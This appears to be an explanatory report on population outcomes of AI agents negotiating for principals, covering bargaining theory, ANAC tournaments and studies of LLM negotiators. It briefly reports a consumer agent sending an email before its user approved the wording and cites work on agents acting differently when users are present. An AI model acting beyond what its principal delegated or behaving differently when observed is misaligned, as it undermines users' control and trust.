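# Population-level outcomes when delegated AI agents bargain with one another at scale

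## Bargaining by delegated agents and how a market of them is judged

In automated negotiation, software bargains for a person or firm, called the principal. The software is a delegated agent if it makes, answers and accepts offers without asking the principal about each step. Many recent agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and a great many principals rely on the same few models.

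Suppose the seller of a used bicycle will accept 60 or more and the buyer will pay up to 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would still accept. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the sale creates a surplus of 40, the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. The price only determines how they divide that surplus. At 80, each gains 20, while at 65, the buyer gains 35 and the seller 5. Neither knows the other's reservation price, and each has a reason to hide their own.

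### Four measures

Efficiency is the share of a market's possible surplus that the completed deals produce. If ten pairs could each make the bicycle sale and nine do, efficiency is 90%, regardless of the prices they agree on.

A deadlock occurs when talks end without a deal, or waste value through delay, even though a deal would have benefited both sides. Aggressive instructions can cause one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition between AI negotiators in which one agent was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value for its own side. Some talks, however, should end without a deal. If the buyer's limit for the bicycle were 50, below the seller's minimum, the seller should keep it, and a raw count of broken-off talks would wrongly include this as a failure.

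Exploitability is how much a counterparty can gain at a principal's expense by tailoring its tactics to that principal's agent. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a buyer, whose agent always opens at 60 and then accepts the midpoint between its offer and the seller's price if that midpoint is below 100. A seller who asks 100 gets 80, while one who has worked out the rule can ask 138 and get 99. Efficiency is 100% in both cases because the sale goes through, but the buyer's gain falls from 20 to 1.

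Strategy convergence occurs when the agents of different principals come to bargain in the same way. Whether this helps depends on the strategy they share. They will close most worthwhile sales if they all move quickly to the midpoint, but few if they all wait for the other side to concede.

Computing efficiency requires knowing the reservation prices. Researchers assign these prices in experiments, but outsiders almost never see them in commerce, which limits what they can conclude from company figures on savings.

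### From one pair to a market

A thousand sales identical to the bicycle sale would produce a total surplus of 40,000. If every seller's agent settles for 3 less than it could have got, 3,000 moves from sellers to buyers and the total stays the same. If 3 in every 100 sales fall through, the total drops by 1,200. The average price reflects the transfer but not the loss, because a failed sale has no price.

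Repetition also changes how much a mistake matters. If sellers each misjudge by 3, independently and in either direction, their errors mostly cancel, and the average error over 1,000 sales is about 0.1. If one model misjudges by 3 in the same direction every time, the average error is still 3. This is a correlated error, which many agents make together because they share its cause. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, argues that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could never afford to approach one by one, so gains and systematic errors both grow with the number of contracts.

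A market can waste surplus even when every pair in it succeeds. Suppose two buyers will pay at most 100 and 70, and two sellers will accept at least 60 and 90. If the buyer at 100 meets the seller at 90, and the buyer at 70 meets the seller at 60, both pairs reach a deal and each deal creates a surplus of 10. If the buyer at 100 had met the seller at 60, that single sale would have created 40, and the other two traders would have been right not to trade. The agents therefore score perfectly when judged pair by pair, even though the market realises only half of the possible surplus.

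Other traders can also reduce the loss from a deadlock. A buyer who gives up on the seller with a limit of 60 and buys an equivalent bicycle from someone with a limit of 65 still realises 35 of the 40. An experiment in which two agents can bargain only with each other will therefore tend to overstate the loss from a deadlock where alternatives are readily available.

An agent becomes more exploitable as it becomes more popular, because sellers have more reason to reverse-engineer the habits of an agent that represents a million buyers than those of one private buyer. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers can copy AI systems easily and so spread a huge training cost over millions of instances. They also warn that errors tolerable in isolation may compound in networks of agents, and that aligning each agent with its own principal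 does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge.

### Why some worthwhile deals fail

Even flawless agents would miss some worthwhile sales. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own reservation price and regard the other's as an independent random draw from a known range. They assumed that the two ranges overlap, that every price within each range is possible, that both parties act in their own interest and may refuse to take part, and that no outsider puts in money. They proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place.

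Their proof covers every possible procedure because it relies on the revelation principle. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Whatever two bargainers do in equilibrium, a broker could ask for their reservation prices in confidence, play their strategies for them and reach the same result, and neither would have a reason to lie to the broker. So it is enough to examine brokers to whom neither bargainer has a reason to lie.

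Such a broker runs a deficit, as the bicycle example shows. The broker can remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's stated limit and paying the seller the buyer's stated limit, since neither can then improve their own price by lying. But the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100, so the broker must cover the difference of 40, which is the entire surplus from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme removes the shortfall. More capable agents do not remove it either, as long as each serves only its own principal and can conceal what it knows.

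The theorem does not hold if everyone knows that sellers' limits lie between 40 and 60 and buyers' between 80 and 100, since a posted price of 70 then allows every sale. It also fails in some cases where the limits can take only a few values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2 then produces a sale exactly when there should be one.

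How much goes missing depends on the setting, and economists have a standard example. Chatterjee and Samuelson, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), studied a game in which buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same moment. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two; otherwise the seller keeps the good. Let the buyer's reservation price *v* (the value) and the seller's reservation price *c* (the cost) each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The game then has an equilibrium in which both offers follow straight lines:

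- the seller asks (2/3)*c* + 1/4
- the buyer offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12

The buyer's line follows from the seller's. Under the seller's rule, asks spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who offers *b* within that range trades with probability (3/2)(*b* − 1/4) and pays (3/4)*b* + 1/16 on average if a trade happens. The buyer's expected gain is that probability times the average gain from a trade, *v* − (3/4)*b* − 1/16, and it is largest at *b* = (2/3)*v* + 1/12. The seller's line follows from the buyer's by the same reasoning.

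The offer reaches the ask, and the two trade, only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. On a scale of 0 to 100, the bicycle seller with a limit of 60 asks 65 and the buyer with a limit of 100 offers 75, so they trade at 70. A buyer with a limit of 80 offers about 62, so the sale fails and a surplus of 20 is lost, although neither side has made a mistake.

*Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives the totals for this uniform case. The average surplus available is 1/6, and trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4 realises 9/64, which is 27/32 of the total, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game realises more in this case. A fixed price of 1/2 realises 75%, but neither party has to guess anything about the other.

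Two more rows help interpret experiments on AI agents. In one, both sides state their true limits in the sealed-offer game. In the other, the seller is honest and the buyer offers two thirds of its true value, which is the best reply to an honest seller.

| Behaviour (values and costs uniform) | Worthwhile sales made | Buyers' share of possible surplus | Sellers' share | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
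| Both state their true limits | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Honest seller, shading buyer | 67% | 67% | 22% | 89% |
| Both shade (the equilibrium above) | 56% | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

The share of worthwhile deals completed can be quite different from the share of surplus captured, so an experiment's deal rate does not measure efficiency. In equilibrium, 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but only 16% of the surplus is lost because the failed sales are the ones with the least to gain.

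Honest agents exceed the supposed efficiency ceiling of 84% because it applies to parties who pursue their own advantage. High efficiency in self-play, where two copies of the same agent negotiate, is therefore ambiguous. The copies may trade well because both are open about their limits. A principal who sends the same agent to negotiate with a shrewder counterparty could lose more than half of the expected gain, as the honest seller does in the table, even though the market's overall efficiency would still be a respectable 89%.

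The 84% benchmark applies to one buyer and one seller whose reservation prices are uniform and independent, and the ceiling differs for other distributions. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the two distributions, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. Previous work had placed that guarantee somewhere between 31.7% and 73.6%. Kang and Vondrák note that the losses vanish as a market gains buyers and sellers, so 84% would be a poor result in a market with many of both.

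Sealed-offer models leave out the time that bargaining takes. Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) models two parties who are unsure whether they should trade at all and can make offers indefinitely. They have to reveal some private information before they can agree, so trade often comes only after a delay that reduces its value. An agent that can exchange a hundred messages in a minute loses less from delay than a person does, but it still has an incentive to hold out.

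### What makes two agents alike

Two language-model agents can resemble each other in four respects: the underlying model, the instructions their principals wrote, the context (all the text an agent can see, including the conversation so far), and the surrounding software, which supplies tools and memory and may impose hard price limits. In a homogeneous population, the agents run on the same or nearly the same model, but the other three can still differ. For example, one principal may tell an agent to be generous and another may tell it to be ruthless. The user's presence is also part of the context, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how it changes an agent's conduct in a negotiation. Agents also vary a little by chance, because a model usually draws each word at random from a list of likely ones. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found correlated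 errors and converging preferences among cooperating agents, and tests this randomness and the mixing of different models as remedies that don't require training new models.

Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents share a model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, splits the unexplained part of each agent's trading into a component shared by its model family, a component shared by the whole market, and individual noise. The market-wide component came mainly from all the agents starting with the same portfolio, so that they ran out of cash or stock at about the same time, whichever model they used. Model and context can also act together. In the route-choice experiment of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running one model stayed near an even split when they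 received only a tip about the roads, but crowded together when they all received the same warning. To attribute a market outcome to model homogeneity, a researcher has to vary the mix of models while keeping the instructions, information and trading rules the same.

### Deployment by late 2026

Delegated bargaining is in regular use in large firms' dealings with suppliers. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone have AI agents that handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) adds that the terms are binding and that rules for governing the agents lag behind. The best-known vendor of this software is the Estonian start-up Pactum. Procurement Magazine (2025) reported that Pactum had more than 50 large enterprises as customers and that its largest single deal was worth $140.5 million, though most of the work is more routine.

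*Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, an IEEE Spectrum extract published by Human Progress, describes how such a system handles a purchase. The system analyses the purchase request alongside earlier requests of the same type, and gathers data on prices and vendors within limits the client sets. A chatbot then sends bidders perhaps three sets of terms, and the vendor says yes or no. If the terms fall within the target range, the purchase goes ahead; otherwise, the talks continue. The language models do not write new contract clauses. One bot can run 2,000 such negotiations at once, mostly with small suppliers.

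The other side in these negotiations is often a human. Pactum, which sells a negotiating agent, advertises that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its agent to a human negotiator, and that its customers typically cut costs by 1 to 7%. The second figure covers only the buyers' savings. These could come from better-designed contracts that raise the total surplus or from suppliers' margins, and nobody can tell which without knowing the suppliers' reservation prices.

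Consumer agents are newer and mostly run errands. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) had an agent called Instinct claim missing points from airlines and collect insurance quotes. It also sent an email before Bhatia had approved the wording, which shows that the limits of what a principal has delegated can be unclear in practice. Some of these agents already contact each other. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, gives two examples, neither of which involved haggling over a price. One user's Instinct asked a sister's Instinct for a Netflix code, and another user had a couple's two agents plan a surprise.

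PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that shopping agents can fill a basket and pay if the retailer allows them. Walmart announced a dedicated gateway for them on October 21, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes a trial version that will start with companies and developers. An agent that fills a basket at the shop's listed prices is buying on someone's behalf without bargaining.

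AI agents do not yet bargain with one another across a full-scale consumer market. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, Salesforce, December 4, 2026) describes a scene, set in "the near future", in which a buyer's assistant talks to the sales agents of three car dealerships. Yossi Levi, founder of the trade outlet Car Dealership Guy, expects car purchases of that kind by 2029, according to Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026). *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) looks further ahead, to linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another too fast for people to supervise in real time. Because no such market exists yet at full scale, researchers have had to build small ones, the oldest of which are tournaments.

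## Tournaments of programmed negotiators: hard and soft strategies

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has taken place every year since 2010. Research teams write negotiating programs, and the organisers make every program bargain with every other. The first edition had seven participants. By 2025 the total across all editions had passed 850, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026). The early programs followed explicit rules, so researchers can trace a good or bad result to a particular behaviour, which is much harder with a language model.

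The 2011 edition is the most useful here because Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, later studied what would happen if the entrants' popularity changed. In each negotiation, two programs bargained over one or more issues, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. They took turns making offers until one accepted or three minutes ran out. Each had a private scoring function that gave every possible deal a utility between 0 and 1, and neither knew which options the other preferred. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. In four of the final's eight scenarios, deals also lost value over time.

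Eighteen teams entered and eight reached the final. Each agent played both sides of every scenario against each of its opponents, and its score was its average utility across these negotiations. Agents could not carry anything they learned from one negotiation into the next, and an agent never met a copy of itself.

### The concession rule

Many negotiating programs decide how much to demand by looking at the clock. The standard rule comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), who had in mind the way British Telecom's departments prepared quotes for customers' networks. At time *t*, a seller with deadline *T* asks for

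min + (1 − α(*t*)) · (max − min), where α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) · (*t*/*T*)^(1/*e*)

Here min is the seller's reservation price, max is the top of its range, and κ is the fraction of that range the seller gives up in its opening offer. As α rises to 1 at the deadline, the ask falls to the reservation price. A buyer's offers rise in the same way.

The exponent *e* sets when the agent concedes. If *e* is below 1, the agent stays close to its opening demand and gives way just before the deadline. Faratin and colleagues call this a Boulware tactic, and "hard" is a shorter name for it. If *e* is above 1, the agent is a Conceder, or "soft", and makes most of its concessions early. Halfway to the deadline, an agent with *e* = 0.2 has made 3% of its total concession, while one with *e* = 2 has made 71%.

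Faratin and colleagues also described tactics that imitate the other side's concessions and tactics that respond to scarcity. In one scarcity tactic, an agent gives itself more time as the number of counterparties rises, so a buyer with ten sellers concedes more slowly than a buyer with two. If the sellers also have many buyers and follow the same rule, both sides concede more slowly, an effect that an experiment on an isolated pair would not show.

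### A worked example

Suppose two agents have to split 100, and each demands 90 − 50·*t*^(1/*e*) at time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1. Both open at 90 and would take 40 at the deadline. They agree as soon as their demands add up to 100 or less. The deal loses value at a constant percentage rate and is worth half as much by the deadline, so a share *x* agreed at time *t* is worth *x*·0.5^*t*.

- Two soft agents (*e* = 2) agree when √*t* = 0.8, at *t* = 0.64. Each takes 50, which is then worth 32.1.
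- Two hard agents (*e* = 0.2) agree when *t*⁵ = 0.8, at *t* ≈ 0.96. Each takes 50, which is then worth 25.8.
- A hard and a soft agent agree when *t*⁵ + √*t* = 1.6, at *t* ≈ 0.92. The hard agent takes 57.8 and the soft one 42.2, and these shares are worth 30.7 and 22.4.

| Own agent | Against soft, value halves | Against hard, value halves | Against soft, delay is free | Against hard, delay is free |
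|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32.1 | 22.4 | 50.0 | 42.2 |
| Hard | 30.7 | 25.8 | 57.8 | 50.0 |

When value halves, a principal in an all-soft market has no reason to switch to a hard agent, because the extra wait would lose more value than the larger share it won would add. A principal in an all-hard market has no reason to switch to a soft agent either. Both uniform populations are therefore equilibria, although the soft one realises 64% of the surplus and the hard one 52%.

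In a mixed market, the better choice depends on the share *p* of other agents that are soft. A soft agent does better if 32.1*p* + 22.4(1 − *p*) exceeds 30.7*p* + 25.8(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above about 71%. Below that, each principal does best with a hard agent, and the market moves towards having only hard agents, which is worse for everyone than having only soft ones. One hard agent is enough to obstruct a negotiation, since a mixed pair realises 53% of the surplus, barely more than two hard agents do.

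If delay doesn't reduce payoffs, the hard agent earns more than the soft one against either kind of opponent, so everyone chooses it. This does no harm in the example, since two hard agents still get 50 each.

Soft agents survive only if delay takes a fairly large share of a deal's value. With these concession curves, an all-soft population is stable only if a deal keeps less than about 59% of its value by the deadline. An all-hard population is stable unless the deal keeps less than about 1.5%. When software can finish a negotiation in seconds, the deal will often lose very little value to delay, which favours hard agents as long as the talks end in a deal.

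The outcome changes if talks can fail. Suppose delay is free and one kind of agent always insists on 60. A soft agent facing it gives in at the last moment and takes 40, but two insistent agents never agree and both get nothing. Two soft agents get 50 each. Each kind does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles where a fifth of the agents insist. Both kinds then earn 48 on average, and 4% of talks end in deadlock. Game theorists call this pattern Hawk–Dove.

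### Tournament scores and self-play

HardHeaded, written by a team at TU Delft, won the 2011 final with an average score of 0.749. It followed a preset curve and conceded very little until late. Baarslag and colleagues later ran the matches the competition had left out, pitting each finalist against a copy of itself. They also measured how far each finalist conceded to two simple opponents, one that conceded steadily and one that never conceded. A concession of 0 means the agent held out for its own favourite deal throughout, and 1 means it went all the way to its opponent's favourite.

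| Agent | Tournament score | Self-play score | Concession to a steady conceder | Concession to a hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.576 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.713 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.688 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.615 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
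| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

HardHeaded, the winner, had the lowest self-play score of the eight agents, at 0.576. IAMhaggler2011, which conceded the most to a steady conceder, had the highest, at 0.776. These are the averages each principal would get if everyone used the same agent. But a market of IAMhaggler2011 agents would not last, because a principal who switched to HardHeaded would get 0.913, while each opponent would get 0.611 against it. If self-play had counted as one more match, Gahboninho would have finished first with 0.736 and HardHeaded second with 0.727.

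The gap is widest in the Energy scenario, where an electricity distributor and a large customer with sharply conflicting interests negotiate over cuts in consumption. HardHeaded averaged 0.637 there during the tournament, but two copies of it never reached a deal and scored zero. ValueModelAgent also deadlocked with itself and with HardHeaded. Because different programs deadlocked as well as copies, the cause was that both sides conceded too little, not that they shared code. Shared code still matters because an agent that concedes little always faces an opponent that does the same when it meets its own copy.

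The scores over all scenarios are consistent with this. HardHeaded earned 0.576 against its own copy, while the seven other finalists earned between 0.556 and 0.651 against it. Nearly every agent scored poorly against HardHeaded, and it won the tournament because it was the only agent that did not have to negotiate against itself.

Hard strategies did well because most of their opponents conceded. Against the steady conceder, the agents that conceded least scored highest, and differences in concession accounted for 86% of the variation in the agents' scores. Against the hardliner, the agents that conceded more tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak. The loss of value from delay also had roughly the effect that the worked example predicts. By the deadline, a deal kept only 42% of its value in the Laptop scenario and 69% in the Company Acquisition scenario. Those were the two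 steepest losses in the final, and IAMhaggler2011 came first in both scenarios.

An agent that never concedes does surprisingly little for its own principal. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) tested a new agent in a tournament of the same kind, which included such a hardliner and a program that made random offers. The hardliner reached deals in 49.6% of its talks and averaged a utility of 0.496, while the random program always reached a deal and averaged 0.440. The hardliner's opponents averaged 0.240, compared with 0.957 for the random program's opponents. The hardliner therefore got its principal 0.056 more than the random program did, but the two sides' combined utility was 0.66 lower.

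### Empirical meta-game analysis

A tournament score measures how well an agent did against one particular field of opponents. If people can see the results, they will switch agents, which will change the field. Empirical meta-game analysis treats the choice of agent as a game in which the principals are the players and each move is picking an agent.

1. Fix a list of available agents.
2. Have every agent bargain many times with every other and with a copy of itself, and average the results into a matrix of payoffs. Eight agents give 64 entries.
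3. Use the matrix to work out what each agent would earn in any mix of the population. Baarslag and colleagues obtained all 6,435 possible line-ups of an eight-player tournament in this way, without running them.
4. Search for line-ups from which no principal would gain by switching alone. If the equilibrium is a mixture, every agent in use earns the same and no unused agent would earn more.
5. If there are several, compare their basins of attraction: the share of starting line-ups that lead to each one when principals switch, one at a time, to whatever pays best.

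Principals who keep switching to better-scoring agents may never settle on a stable pair. In two-player negotiations among the 2011 finalists, these switches form a cycle. Suppose one principal uses Gahboninho and the other uses Nice Tit-for-Tat, an agent that answers concessions with concessions. The first principal earns 0.728 and would get 0.793 by switching to AgentK2. The second principal then earns 0.683 and would get 0.744 by switching to Gahboninho. That leaves the first principal with 0.633, and switching to Nice Tit-for-Tat would raise this to 0.716 and restore the original pair of agents. Every other pairing of finalists eventually leads into this cycle, which does not include HardHeaded.

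With eight players, Baarslag and colleagues found one equilibrium of seven Gahboninhos and one Nice Tit-for-Tat. Of the starting line-ups, 37% lead to this equilibrium, and the other 63% end in a cycle in which HardHeaded agents score highest whenever they are present. If principals can choose only among the top three finalists, 92% of line-ups lead to everyone using Gahboninho.

Gahboninho uses its first few bids to test whether its opponent is adapting to it. It concedes almost nothing to an opponent that adapts, but gives way to an immovable one to save the deal. It can therefore exploit soft agents and still reach agreements with hard ones, including its own copies.

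Its success also shows that strategies can converge without a common supplier, because principals who each pick the best performer can end up with the same agent. This uniformity does not have to lower average utility. A market of Gahboninhos averages 0.713, slightly more than the 0.689 that the eight finalists averaged in their mixed tournament. A market of HardHeadeds, however, would average well below 0.689. These utilities are on each principal's private scale, so their average is only a rough proxy for efficiency.

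The equilibrium depends heavily on what the agents are negotiating about. In the Energy scenario, it consists of seven Gahboninhos and one HardHeaded. This follows the Hawk–Dove pattern, since the lone hard agent scores highest but any other agent that switched to its strategy would do worse. In the Grocery scenario, the agents have to search through many poor deals to find one that suits both sides, and 54% of line-ups lead to a market made up entirely of IAMhaggler2011.

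An equilibrium found this way holds only for the agents and scenarios tested, and small changes to either can matter a lot. DoNA came second in the 2014 competition, yet *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that every other agent outperformed it in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. Another limitation is that the 2011 analysis keeps each pair together until the deadline, so an agent cannot leave a stubborn opponent for a more reasonable one.

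### Recent editions

The competition has since added leagues in which an agent negotiates with more than one counterparty. In the main league of 2025, a "center" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents in turn, and its score depended on the combination of deals it made. In one scenario, a job hunter talked to several employers and kept the best offer. The two joint winners scored 0.71 and 0.73 as center agents and less than 0.09 as edge agents. The two roles use different scoring functions, but part of this gap probably arises because the center can turn down one edge agent and try the next.

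The competition's Supply Chain Management League comes closer to a real market. Programs run factories that negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once, and a factory pays a penalty if it cannot deliver what it promised. In 2025, eleven teams competed in the simpler of its two tracks, where goods perish daily. One of the three joint winners, AlmostEqualAgent, shares the surplus in proportion and tries to agree quickly. Another, CostAverseAgent, prioritized avoiding losses over seeking profit. Aydoğan and colleagues note that simple rules fitted to the task beat elaborate models of the opponent for the second year in a row. HardHeaded would have easily exploited an approach like AlmostEqualAgent's, but that approach shared first place in a market with alternative partners and penalties. The league ranks factories by their own profit, so its results do not show how much the market as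 a whole gained.

The 2026 edition ended in Bremen on August 20, and ANAC (2026) lists a new league for 2027 in which an agent negotiates alongside a human partner. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), the main league now scores an agent on both the deal it gets and how well it misleads its opponent. The league's final leaderboard covered 40 teams and 25,600 negotiations. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, concealed preferences make some worthwhile sales fail, so a high score in this league is not evidence of efficient bargaining.

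Plain hard bargaining still does well on average. SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) records a small practice tournament held in May 2026, with five entrants and 700 negotiations. A plain Boulware agent came first with a mean score of 5,075 out of 10,000, ahead of the competition's default agent with 4,862. But the Boulware agent scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations, presumably because the talks failed, while the default agent never scored below 446. A firm that negotiates thousands of contracts might accept that risk for the higher average more readily than someone selling a single car.

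### Language models as the available agents

A person who delegates to a language model also has to choose which one, so the same analysis applies. *GLEE* (2024), a set of language-based economic games, describes this choice as a meta-game between two users, who each pick a model before knowing the details of the game. *GLEE* found no model that was best for both efficiency and fairness against all the others, and the outcome depended a good deal on how well the two models suited each other. A single efficiency rating for a model would therefore be misleading.

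Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), carried out a full meta-game analysis of agents dividing a set of items that each side valued differently. The agents included nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and simple programmed strategies. The researchers estimated the payoffs, found the equilibria, and repeatedly resampled their data to see how much chance could have affected the results.

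They then judged the agents on three measures of performance at equilibrium. Regret is the payoff a player gives up by using a particular agent instead of the best one available. Welfare is the total value the two sides obtain. The third measure is envy-freeness, which means that neither side would rather have the other's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit.

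One of the programmed strategies, called Tough, was rigid like the tournament hardliners and exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. This is a practical reason to put crude, stubborn programs on the list. Models that bargain reasonably with one another can look safe until they meet an agent that refuses to move, and in an open market somebody has a reason to send one. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the ranking of companies should carry little weight now.

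Newer models are harder to exploit. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models negotiate four-issue contracts with private values and found that their earnings closely followed their general ranking in strategic games, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Some agents accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away, but the five weaker models accepted all except one of these.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* tested over 30 models in more than 5,000 games and found that joint efficiency rose with capability, as did the amount that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones. In the meta-game, a principal whose opponents upgrade therefore has a reason to upgrade too, even if the older agent bargained well with equally capable agents. This is another way that principals could end up using the same few models.

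Better instructions can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Smithline and colleagues also tried prompts with increasing amounts of strategic advice, which reduced blatant mistakes.

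## Many people instructing one model: two studies of delegated bargaining

Smithline and colleagues wrote their experiment's prompts themselves. In everyday use, each principal supplies their own instructions, and when every agent runs on the same model, those instructions are the main remaining source of differences between agents. How strongly they affect bargaining determines whether the population can still contain many strategies or the agents will bargain alike whatever their principals asked for. Two studies tested this effect by having many people write instructions for agents that then bargained with one another.

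### The MIT competition

The larger study is the competition mentioned earlier, in which other agents walked away from a ruthless negotiator. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues recruited 278 people to write prompts for negotiating agents. The entrants came from more than 40 countries, according to MIT Sloan. About three in ten had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and a fifth had no background in computer science.

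Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The organisers chose it because it was cheap and followed instructions closely in pilot tests. They also set its randomness low and opened every prompt by telling the model to forget anything it knew about negotiation and take all its behaviour from the entrant's text. These choices all strengthen the effect of the entrants' instructions. The competition therefore shows how much agents on one model can differ when the setup favours instructions. Instructions might have less effect in a consumer product with its own built-in prompt.

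Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted a prompt for a scenario they had not seen, the sale of a used table. The organisers told them how their agents had done compared with the others and gave them five days to revise their prompts in a better practice environment. In the final, 197 agents bargained over three things:

- **A used chair.** The seller could sell it to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one from a shop for $120. Every sale therefore created a surplus of $80.
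- **An employment contract**, between a recruiter and a candidate.
- **A rental contract**, between a landlord and a tenant.

The two contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so an agent could concede a minor point to win a major one. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if the talks failed. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 392 negotiations per agent in each scenario and 180,098 in the whole competition. The organisers ranked agents on the value they claimed, the joint value they created, the impression they left on the other agent, and how few messages they needed.

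The agents performed very differently despite sharing a model. In the chair sale, they reached deals in 40% to 86% of their talks, and their average gains, counting failed talks as zero, ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. They all faced nearly the same opponents, and luck explains little of the spread. If the prompts had made no difference, the standard deviation of the agents' average gains would have been about $1.60, but it was $4.59.

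The agents did poorly as a market. Every chair sale created the same $80 surplus, so efficiency in that scenario equals the deal rate, which averaged 68%. The agents lost almost a third of the surplus to deadlock, although a fixed price of $80 would have suited every pair. Only 63% of the rental negotiations succeeded.

The prompts had a large effect on whether two agents reached a deal and hardly any on how much the deal was worth. In the rental scenario, the average joint value of an agent's negotiations ranged from 2,708 to 4,891 points. A failed negotiation counts as 1,000 points, and the differences come almost entirely from how often talks failed, rather than from some agents finding better terms for both sides. When two agents did agree, the contract was worth about 5,460 points in total in the rental scenario and about 4,290 in the employment one, with standard deviations of only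 264 and 87. The shared model may have steered the agents towards similar compromises, or the scoring may have given most sensible contracts a similar total. Rerunning the same prompts on other models would help to separate the two explanations.

Some agents accepted deals that were worse than no deal. In one exchange that Vaccaro and colleagues reproduce, a buyer's agent paid $126 for the chair, with a small cushion included, when the shop was asking $120. The table sale must have included many such mistakes. Each side gained about $50 per deal on average, with a standard deviation of $63. The standard deviation could not have exceeded $50 if every price had fallen between the two sides' outside options.

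### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues used two traits from research on human negotiators to explain part of the differences between agents. Warmth means being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance means being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious offer or pointing to a good alternative. The two are separate scales, so an agent can be high or low on both. An entry called Therapist 2.0, instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get a better deal, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. The ruthless agent scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

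The scores measure the agents' prompts, not their conduct. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rated each prompt once for how much it emphasised each trait, from 0 to 100. As a check, one of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect).

The table gives the estimated effect of 50 more points on either scale. "All talks" includes those that failed.

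| Scenario | Talks ending in a deal | Warmth: own side, all talks | Warmth: other side, all talks | Warmth: own side, deals only | Dominance: own side, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | +$14 | −$6 | no clear effect |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | +$5 | no clear effect | +$4 |
| Employment | 69% | +112 points | +149 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental | 63% | +228 points | +325 points | −88 points | no clear effect |

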